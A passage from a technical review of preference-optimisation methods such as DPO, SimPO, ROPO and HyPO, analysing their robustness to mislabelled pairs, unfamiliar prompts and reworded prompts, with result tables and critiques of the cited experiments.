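| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Reddit, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
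|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| IPO | 88.5 | 87.3 | 82.9 | 62.0 | 57.0 | 45.2 |
| cDPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

With 40% of labels flipped, DPO lost 8 points on UltraFeedback and 13 on Reddit, while ROPO lost about 3 on each. rDPO fell less than DPO but started lower, so it beat DPO only at the highest error rate. Liang and colleagues attribute rDPO's weak results partly to the difficulty of setting ε to the true error rate.

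ROPO leads by 16 points on Reddit even when no errors are added to the labels, so added errors can't explain that lead. Liang and colleagues take it as a sign that the original labels contain many mistakes. But ROPO also trains on new pairs that include the model's own answers, which could help even if every label were correct.

Liang and colleagues also tested the parts of ROPO separately on UltraFeedback. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Filtering raised it to 88.1%, and adding new answers lowered it slightly to 87.7%. They call filtering the most effective part, but in these figures the new loss raised the win rate about twice as much as filtering did.

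Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. They measured how often the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly and how often GPT-4 chose the model's answers over the dataset's.

| Method | Ranking accuracy, 0% flipped | 40% flipped | Win rate, 0% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
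| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO scored highest on every measure, but its win rate was five points higher with 40% of labels flipped than with none. Ranking accuracy fell, as expected, because random errors can't add information about what people prefer. The errors may have slowed training and so limited over-optimisation, or the difference may be partly chance. Either way, the win rates are weaker evidence of resistance to noise than the ranking accuracies. On the larger Llama-2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons, rDPO 60.5%, DPO 59.1% and cDPO 53.5%.

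A supervised term can also protect against wrong labels if its own data are clean. Saeidi and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in every pair, and DPO's scores on GSM8K and Arena-Hard fell to zero. Their method, which also trains on gold answers, kept much of its performance. The experiment added no errors to the gold answers, so it doesn't show what happens when the supervised data are wrong too.

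Real labelling errors are probably less random than those in these experiments. Labellers probably make more mistakes on close pairs, where a flipped label does less harm. But they may also share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and then their errors all favour the same kind of answer. rDPO's correction doesn't cover that case. Dr. DPO and ROPO won't identify the biased labels as errors either, because a model that has learned the bias will give them a low loss.

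These noise experiments mostly test DPO and its variants, so SimPO's sensitivity to wrong labels remains unclear. Like DPO, SimPO gives a pair more gradient weight when its label contradicts the model, and SimPO's target margin increases that weight further. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that LN-DPO may be less sensitive because its margin shrinks or becomes negative when the reference model favours the rejected answer, which would often happen if the label were wrong. They did not test this with mislabelled data.

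## Prompts and answers unlike the training data

A preference dataset contains a limited range of prompts and usually only two answers to each. After training, the model may drift towards answers unlike any in the data, or a user may send it a prompt from a domain that the data left out. A model trained on cooking questions might produce a bizarre new recipe, for example, or a user might ask it about tax. Developers can detect drifting answers by sampling from the model during training, but samples about cooking won't show how it handles other subjects.

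### Data coverage

Coverage describes how well the answers in a dataset represent the answers that a policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to compare DPO with RLHF. They assume that the answers in the pairs came from the reference model, and they measure coverage by the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities:

$$C = \max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

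Global coverage means that one limit, $C_{\text{glo}}$, holds for every possible policy. Local coverage requires a limit, $C_{\text{loc}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Both of their guarantees assume that the learned reward is accurate on average for the reference model's answers, with a mean squared error of ε. The trained policy's shortfall from the best possible value of the RLHF objective is then at most proportional to

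$$\text{DPO:}\quad C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{RLHF:}\quad C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The RLHF result also assumes that the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, which is realistic because developers often clip or normalise rewards. As shown earlier, bounded rewards limit the KL divergence, so local coverage is enough. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio with no such bound.

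Song and colleagues also prove that a small average error doesn't protect DPO when global coverage fails. Their example resembles the earlier three-answer prompt, except that the reference model never produces $y_3$. Suppose the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by δ. Each answer then has only $e^{-\delta/\beta}$ times its optimal probability, and the remainder goes to $y_3$:

$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\delta/\beta}$$

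With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives $y_3$ a probability of 10%, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%. The error is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the DPO loss. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases.

A real language model gives every text some probability, so global coverage holds, but the limit on the ratio is enormous. The rejected answer in the first section's worked example had a log-probability of −160 under the reference model. For a policy that always gave that answer, the ratio would be $e^{160}$, about $10^{69}$. A bound that large guarantees nothing in practice. The RLHF bound is never worse and can be much better, although $C_{\text{loc}}$ can grow exponentially with the KL divergence.

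The theorem compares worst cases, so it doesn't imply that every DPO run will do worse than RLHF. Song and colleagues prove the failure for DPO and IPO but only conjecture that it extends to other losses computed on fixed pairs, which would include SimPO.

### HyPO

An explicit KL penalty would rule out the bad solutions, but calculating it requires answers from the current policy. HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), which Song and colleagues propose, generates these answers during training and adds the penalty to DPO:

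$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The new answers don't need labels, because the penalty depends only on the two models' probabilities. HyPO therefore needs no reward model, though generating answers slows training.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with three runs per method. With Pythia-2.8B, HyPO averaged a 50.5% win rate and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. With Pythia-1.4B, HyPO's win rate was four points higher than DPO's, but results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO. HyPO penalises KL divergence directly, so the lower divergence is expected. The higher win rates are better evidence that some of DPO's drift was harmful.

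### Unseen answers can be better

Probability that moves to unseen answers can be useful. Song and colleagues give an example with three answers that share features. The answers $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. Both weights start at 1, so the answers start out equally likely.

Suppose the data contain one pair, in which $y_2$ beats $y_3$. DPO then raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second. When the weights reach 3 and −1, the probabilities are as follows:

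| Answer | In the data | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | No | 0.333 | 0.867 |
| $y_2$ | Preferred | 0.333 | 0.117 |
| $y_3$ | Rejected | 0.333 | 0.016 |

The preferred answer, $y_2$, has become less likely, while $y_1$, which has more of the feature that distinguished $y_2$ from the rejected answer, has become more likely. The model has generalised correctly if $y_1$ is the best answer, but not if labellers preferred $y_2$ because it balanced the two features. Song and colleagues argue that DPO can find good answers outside the training data in this way when the preference pairs cover the relevant features well. Without shared features, DPO may instead make bad answers more likely.

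### On-policy pairs for safety and code

The theory implies that DPO does better when its pairs resemble the model's own answers. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, in a comparison with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. As Zeng and colleagues explain, PPO clips its objective to discourage large changes in a token's probability in one update.

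Xu and colleagues started with Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then used preference pairs from SafeRLHF. The preferred answer in each pair was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Separate models rated safety and helpfulness. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model that SafeRLHF's developers released.

| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
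|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8 | +2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Round 2 | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| Round 3 | 99.9 | −3.26 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |

Xu and colleagues credit the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% to a closer match between the model and the data. But the extra SFT used safe answers from SafeRLHF, so the model may have learned safety directly from them.

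For the on-policy rounds, they started from this second SFT model, generated new answers each round and had a reward model label them. After one round, 86.7% of answers were safe, compared with 71.8% with the original pairs. Because the source of the labels also changed, the gain can't be attributed to on-policy data alone. By the third round, DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

On-policy pairs helped less with competitive programming, where test cases provide almost perfect labels. On CodeContests, CodeLlama-34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, it solved none and often wrote meaningless code. Repeated DPO on newly generated programs reached only 3.2%. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark, repeated DPO lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO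 raised it to 44.4%.

Some of the APPS pairs were only partly on-policy. When the model wrote no correct program for a problem, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the preferred answer and one of the model's incorrect programs as the rejected one. Later experiments in mathematics suggest that such mixed pairs can do harm.

### How the two gradients interact

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, explain the drift towards unseen answers by differentiating the DPO loss with respect to each answer's probability. If $w$ is the pair's gradient weight, the two derivatives are

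$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w|x)} = -\frac{\beta w}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l|x)} = \frac{\beta w}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}$$

When the preferred answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.02, the loss's derivative with respect to the rejected answer's probability is ten times as large in magnitude as its derivative with respect to the preferred answer's. At 0.3 and 0.001, it is 300 times as large. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO's updates increasingly go towards suppressing the rejected answer and lose control over the preferred one. Because the two answers share tokens and patterns, the preferred answer's probability then tends to fall too, and the lost probability spreads to answers outside the training data.

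The growing ratio overstates the imbalance because training adjusts the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. A given change in log-probability changes a smaller probability by a smaller amount. This cancels the denominators, so training pushes equally hard on both log-probabilities. Yan and colleagues report in their own appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale for both answers.

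However, DPO keeps pushing the two answers apart for a long time. Once a pair is well separated, making the rejected answer another 1,000 times less likely only halves $w$ at β = 0.1, so the model continues to learn from an answer that it would almost never give.

Yan and colleagues show that SimPO's derivative for the rejected answer also grows without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero, if β is smaller than the answer's length in tokens. Nearly every answer meets this condition at the usual β of 2.0 to 2.5. They derived this from the loss and did not train a SimPO model.

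Yan and colleagues tested DPO on a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred answers gained probability at first, then lost it to the unseen answers. To imitate on-policy data, they started an answer at a probability of 0.12, and for off-policy data they started it at 0.02. When both answers in a pair started at 0.12, the best answer reached about 0.6 and the unseen answers gained little probability. They trained the network on the same pairs many times, which exaggerates the effect compared with a normal DPO run.

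Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is also worst for improbable rejected answers. But that effect should move the lost probability mainly to the model's most likely tokens, whereas Yan and colleagues describe a random spread.

### Mathematical pairs from different sources

To test the effect on language models, Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on problems from MATH. For the on-policy pairs, the 33B model wrote eight answers to each problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and the worst. For the off-policy pairs, the preferred answers were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected answers came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave the models' answers full marks on MATH and on SuperCLUE-Math, a dataset used only for testing.

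| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | 13B, MATH (%) | 13B, SuperCLUE (%) | 33B, MATH (%) | 33B, SuperCLUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

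Training on Baichuan2's answers most clearly helped the 13B model, but those answers came from a larger model in the same family. Yan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the two models share training data and have similar output probabilities. Even so, the 13B model may have benefited from learning from a stronger model.

For the 33B model, the pairs really were its own. It scored only 1.3 points higher on MATH with them than with entirely off-policy pairs, which is within the margin of error for 2,000 problems, and no higher on SuperCLUE. Compared with the model before DPO, mixed pairs raised its MATH score by 2.5 to 3.5 points but lowered its SuperCLUE score by 5 to 7 points, so testing only on familiar problems would not have revealed the damage. A mismatch in style between two sources can't fully explain the loss, because the dataset and Qwen are also different sources.

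Yan and colleagues attribute the success of on-policy pairs to a slower fall in the rejected answers' probability. In the 13B runs, the rejected answers' average log-probability per token fell by 0.06 with Baichuan2's pairs and by 0.12 to 0.31 in the other three runs, but among those three, a larger fall went with a higher MATH score. At both model sizes, the preferred answers became less likely only in the runs with Baichuan2's pairs, so the best results came with a small amount of likelihood displacement.

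### The implicit reward as a classifier

DPO's implicit reward can rank any two answers, so researchers can compare it with a separate reward model. The implicit reward's accuracy in new domains matters if developers want to use a DPO model to label new preference pairs.

Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B both with DPO and as a reward model on the same data, then measured how often each ranked held-out pairs correctly. DPO's accuracy fluctuated more than the reward model's. In its second pass over MATH, DPO ranked every training pair correctly, but its held-out accuracy rose much more slowly, a sign of overfitting. These results are only weak evidence about new domains, because the paper's training curves cover both evaluation datasets, HH-RLHF and MATH.

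Yan and colleagues attribute the reward model's stability to its gradients, which are equal and opposite for the two scores. But DPO's gradients are also equal and opposite with respect to its implicit rewards. The difference more likely arises because a reward model has a separate output for its score, whereas DPO must express every score through the probabilities with which it writes text. Those probabilities have to sum to one, so changing one answer's reward affects others.

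A separate reward model can also score unfamiliar answers wrongly. Xu and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO and PPO's reward model both overrated some answers outside the data. DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas the KL penalty kept PPO's policy from following its reward model's errors. RLHF's advantage on unseen answers may therefore come as much from this penalty as from a more accurate reward model.

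### Safety prompts from other benchmarks

Safety training has to work on requests that its data didn't anticipate. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, propose ShaPO, which tries to make safe behaviour less sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters. It works as follows:

1. Train a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe answers using the model's internal representations. Select the 1% of neurons most closely aligned with it.
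2. Shift the parameters of those neurons slightly in the direction that most increases the preference loss.
3. Calculate the gradient at the shifted point and use it to update the original parameters.

ShaPO-T applies this procedure to a loss such as DPO's. It took about twice as long to train as DPO on Llama-3-8B. ShaPO-R replaces the recorded labels with probabilities from a safety reward model.

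Yang and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on four other safety benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3-8B's answers that one of their two judge models rated unsafe.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | Do-Not-Answer | HH-RLHF | SaladBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.5 | 54.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 26.6 | 14.2 | 23.1 | 31.6 | 41.0 |
| rDPO | 6.6 | 1.2 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
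| Dr. DPO | 4.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| ShaPO-T | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| ShaPO-R | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

DPO's safety training carried over to new prompts fairly well, judging by the share of unsafe answers it removed. That share was 61% on the familiar PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and between 53% and 74% on the other benchmarks. DPO's result on HarmBench looks much worse than its result on familiar prompts, but HarmBench was also the hardest benchmark before training.

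Most of ShaPO's lead over DPO appears to come from Dr. DPO. The ShaPO-R figure for PKU-SafeRLHF matches what Yang and colleagues report for ShaPO-R combined with Dr. DPO. When they added the parameter shifts to plain DPO, the average rate of unsafe answers on the four new benchmarks fell only from 28.8% to 26.3%. Dr. DPO alone reduced it to 3.7%. They used the same β and learning rate for all these methods, so plain DPO may have been undertrained.

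These scores measure only safety, so a model that also refused harmless requests would still do well on them. HarmBench and SaladBench include adversarial and disguised requests, but the tests don't compare a familiar prompt with a reworded version of it. Yang and colleagues flipped training labels in their other robustness test.

None of these experiments includes a trained SimPO model, so they can't show whether removing the reference model makes behaviour in new domains better or worse. In Ahrabian and colleagues' comparison, SimPO's best run was slightly ahead of DPO's on test prompts from a different dataset, but the shift was mild because the training and test datasets both contain conversations about helpfulness and safety. Comparisons on GSM8K after chat training mainly test whether a model keeps its existing mathematical skill, not whether the preferences it learned extend to mathematics.

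## Reworded and misspelled prompts

Users word the same request differently and make spelling mistakes, which can change a model's answer. A prompt perturbation is a change to a prompt's wording or layout that keeps its meaning. Common kinds are typos, extra or missing spaces, paraphrases, and changes to the template, which is the fixed text around a question, such as "Question:" and "Answer:". Whether a change keeps the meaning depends on the task. A typo is harmless in a question about tax, but not in a sentence the user wants proofread. Perturbations differ from new domains, where the subject is unfamiliar, and from mislabelled pairs, which Chowdhury and colleagues and others also treat as a robustness problem.

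### The Prompt Sensitivity Index

Researchers often measure sensitivity by the change in accuracy, but accuracy can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a different wrong answer to each wording. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, instead measure how much an answer's probability changes when one wording replaces another. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be $N$ wordings of a prompt and $y_j$ the model's answer to $x_j$. The sensitivity for that prompt is

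$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y_j|}\left|\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j|x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_j|x_j)}\right|$$

The Prompt Sensitivity Index (POSIX) is the average of ψ over all prompts in a dataset.

Suppose a prompt has two wordings. The model's answer to the first has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −4, which drops to −9 under the second wording. Its answer to the second has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −10, which drops to −14 under the first. The drops in log-probability per token are 5/10 = 0.5 and 4/20 = 0.2. The terms with $i = j$ are zero, so ψ is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. Switching to the other wording therefore changes a typical token's probability by a factor of about 1.4.

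Preference training can concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer tokens, and this alone might increase POSIX. If a model chooses between two one-token answers, A and B, and always gives the more likely one, multiplying its scores by 5 before the softmax concentrates its probabilities without changing any answer.

| Case | Probability of A, wording 1 | Probability of A, wording 2 | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
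| Answer changes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Answer changes, scores × 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.03 |
| Answer stays the same | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Answer stays the same, scores × 5 | 0.986 | 0.99998 | 0.01 |

Concentration makes the model look five times as sensitive if rewording the prompt changes its answer, and far less sensitive if it doesn't. Long answers to two wordings nearly always differ somewhere, so on open-ended prompts the increase is probably more common than the decrease.

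Chatterjee and colleagues deliberately count changes in confidence as sensitivity, even when the answer stays the same. This is a drawback when comparing a model before and after preference training, because a higher POSIX could mean that rewording changes the model's answers more often, or only that its probabilities have become more concentrated. Counting how often the answer's meaning changes would help separate the two.

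### Preference pairs contain only one wording

The DPO and SimPO losses compare two answers to a prompt as it is worded in the dataset. If the scaled gap $\beta h$ between the answers is 2 for that wording, the DPO loss is 0.127. With a typo in the prompt, the gap might be 2, 0.5 or −1, but the loss is still 0.127 because the misspelled prompt isn't in the data. SimPO's target margin γ likewise applies only to the wording in the dataset.

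Training on one wording still affects others, because they share the model's parameters. Let $d = g_w - g_l$ be the direction of a small DPO step, as in the analysis of likelihood displacement, and $d'$ the same difference of gradients for the reworded prompt. The two gaps then change in proportion to

$$\Delta h(x) \propto \|d\|^2, \qquad \Delta h(x') \propto d\cdot d'$$

If $d$ and $d'$ have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the gap for the reworded prompt grows 90% as fast as the gap for the original. If the similarity is 0.3, it grows 30% as fast. Once the gap for the original wording is large, the pair's gradient weight shrinks, and training on it does little to widen the other gap further.

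POSIX and SimPO's reward both use log-probability per token, so each term of POSIX is the difference between an answer's SimPO rewards under two wordings, divided by β. A SimPO model whose rewards didn't depend on the wording would have a POSIX of zero. However, SimPO's loss never compares one answer under two wordings, so it doesn't train the model towards a POSIX of zero.

DPO's implicit reward measures only the change from the reference (SFT) model. Even if an answer's reward were identical for two wordings of a prompt, its log-probability would differ between them by as much as it does in the reference model. DPO could therefore train in the same preference for both wordings and still leave the SFT model's sensitivity to wording in place.

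### Evidence from base and chat models

No published experiment appears to measure one model's sensitivity to rewording before and after DPO or SimPO, or to compare the two methods directly on reworded prompts. In related work, *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built SFT data and preference pairs to make models obey system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Their tests include user messages that conflict with those instructions, but they don't test rewording, which would mean changing the wording of a request while keeping its meaning the same.

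The closest evidence comes from comparing base models with their chat versions, which have had further training. Chatterjee and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended instructions from Alpaca, and made 60 variants of each prompt: 20 with typos in up to eight tokens, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrased by GPT-3.5 Turbo. To isolate the effect of SFT, they also trained two base models on FLAN, an instruction dataset with many multiple-choice questions and templates. The table shows the POSIX scores.

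| Dataset and perturbation | Llama-2-7B, base | FLAN only | Chat | Mistral-7B, base | FLAN only | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, typos | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MMLU, templates | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| MMLU, paraphrases | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Alpaca, typos | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Alpaca, templates | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
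| Alpaca, paraphrases | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The chat and instruct versions scored lower than the FLAN-only models in eight of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were template changes on MMLU, where FLAN's many templates probably helped, and paraphrases on Alpaca. Llama-2's score for Alpaca paraphrases barely rose after training on FLAN but was more than twice as high in the chat version. The chat versions of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B also had higher scores for these paraphrases than their base versions.

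The comparison doesn't show whether preference training caused that rise. The chat models weren't trained from the FLAN-only models, and their developers used their own SFT data instead of FLAN. More concentrated probabilities could also have raised the scores.

### The loss used in SFT

If DPO can inherit sensitivity from its reference model, the preceding SFT stage deserves attention. The usual SFT loss counts only the tokens of the answer. In Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, the loss also includes the tokens of the prompt, and each kind of token has its own weight:

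$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WIT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\Big[\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt tokens}}\log p_t + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{answer tokens}}\log p_t\Big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of a token, and $n$ is the number of tokens with a nonzero weight. The usual loss has $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. The researchers trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, varying each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They then measured POSIX on variants of 5,000 Alpaca prompts.

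The usual loss gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because each combination had about 35 settings, and any one of them would rarely come first by chance. The stronger evidence is that lower weights on answer tokens consistently reduced sensitivity, and that the usual loss often left a model more sensitive than its base version, as with Llama-3-8B on all three datasets.

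Reducing the weight on answers can lower performance on chat benchmarks. An answer weight of at least 0.6 was best in 18 of 30 cases on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, whereas a weight below 0.4 was best in 9 of 15 cases on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a moderate weight as a compromise between performance and stability.

They also ran DPO on the resulting models. With the SFT settings that had scored best before DPO, average benchmark scores after DPO were 2.4% higher in relative terms than with the usual SFT loss, so some of the performance benefit survives DPO. The POSIX results cover only the SFT models, so it is unknown whether the lower sensitivity also survives.

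### How sensitive recent models are

Much larger models are also sensitive to such changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) perturbed widely used benchmarks and tested open-weight models and two commercial models from 2025. Word-level changes include typos, split words and extra spaces. Padding adds characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases. For each type, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost under the most harmful perturbation, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

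| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so the typical loss is smaller. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 points. Combining perturbations can reduce accuracy much more, and some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU accuracy by up to about 45%. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its average loss under three word-level perturbations from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

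Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance in correctness into a part from differences between questions and a part from differences in wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all ten wordings and another under only five. The variance between questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within a question is 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the total. Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial models. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each test once and couldn't separate the effect of wording from randomness in the model's output.

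Paraphrases did little harm to most of these models, although they produced high POSIX scores on Alpaca. These results are compatible because a paraphrase can change how a model words a long answer without changing which option it picks in a multiple-choice test. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for *Brittlebench*, and its standardised language may also have made some questions easier.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an explanation for the effect of typos. If two wordings produce the internal vectors $h_0$ and $h_1$ at some layer of the network, the log-probability of the next token $y$ differs between them by approximately no more than

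$$\big\|\nabla_h \log\pi(y|h_0)\big\|\cdot\|h_1 - h_0\|$$

In models with up to 4 billion parameters, typos moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes to spacing, letter case and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Typos break words into unfamiliar tokens, whereas these paraphrases replaced only one to three words. The distance between vectors also grew from layer to layer. This distance only sets an upper limit on how much the outputs can differ, so a large distance doesn't prove that they differ much. Liu and Chu found better evidence that the distance matters when they forced the vectors to be equal at one layer and sensitivity fell.

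Neither study compares a model before and after preference training, so their results can't be credited to it or blamed on it.

### Training on several wordings

Developers can reduce sensitivity without training by adding a solved example to the prompt, though this makes every prompt longer. In the POSIX experiments, one example lowered the base Mistral-7B's sensitivity score for template changes on MMLU from 1.22 to 0.20, but it lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score only from 1.46 to 1.39.

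Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, used four models from two families to compare methods that build stability into the model during SFT. The simplest trains on several paraphrases of each instruction. A second adds a consistency term that penalises differences between the model's output distributions for two wordings. A third adds a contrastive term that brings the internal representations of equivalent wordings closer together.

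Ordinary training averages the gradients from different wordings, which often conflict. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings gave gradients with opposite signs, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' magnitude. Sadrieh therefore developed two methods that merge the gradients differently. For each parameter, both methods find the sign that most of the gradients share and average only the gradients with that sign. If three wordings give gradients of +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is 1.3, while the merged gradient is 2.5. One method first discards small gradients, and the other discards gradients at random and rescales the rest.

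Merging nearly halved the variation between wordings on individual examples in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of overall accuracy. However, it needs a separate gradient for each wording, which takes extra memory or time. Training on paraphrases gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variation. Neither did the added consistency and contrastive terms, whose benefits on the training data didn't carry over to the test data.

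These experiments concern SFT, but the same ideas could apply to preference pairs. The simplest version would copy each pair with a reworded prompt and keep the label, provided that the new wording doesn't change which answer is better. Adding more copies may not help, however. *Every FLOP Counts*, a report on the Ling models, found that repeating prompts with varied answers in DPO data did not improve results, and it recommends diverse, unique prompts instead. Those prompts were repeated without rewording, so the result is only weak evidence against using reworded copies.

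A consistency term for DPO could penalise the squared difference between the gaps $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ for two wordings of the same prompt. It would roughly double the computation per pair, because the model would have to score both answers under both wordings. Even if the gaps were equal, differences between wordings that come from the reference model would remain, so the term would help DPO most if the SFT model were already stable.

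## Benchmark gains and performance in use

The main evidence for SimPO is its scores on chat benchmarks, where another language model judges the answers. A developer also needs to know what else changed during training, and whether users would agree with the judge.

### Higher chat scores, lower mathematics scores

Meng and colleagues trained four starting models with each preference method, and SimPO reached the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with all four. They also ran six older benchmarks with fixed correct answers, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3-Instruct (8 billion parameters).

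| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference optimisation | 26.0 | 22.3 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 59.0 |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 50.7 | 65.6 | 60.7 |
| KTO | 33.1 | 26.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| ORPO | 28.5 | 25.8 | 64.6 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| CPO | 28.9 | 28.8 | 67.4 | 67.1 | 54.0 |

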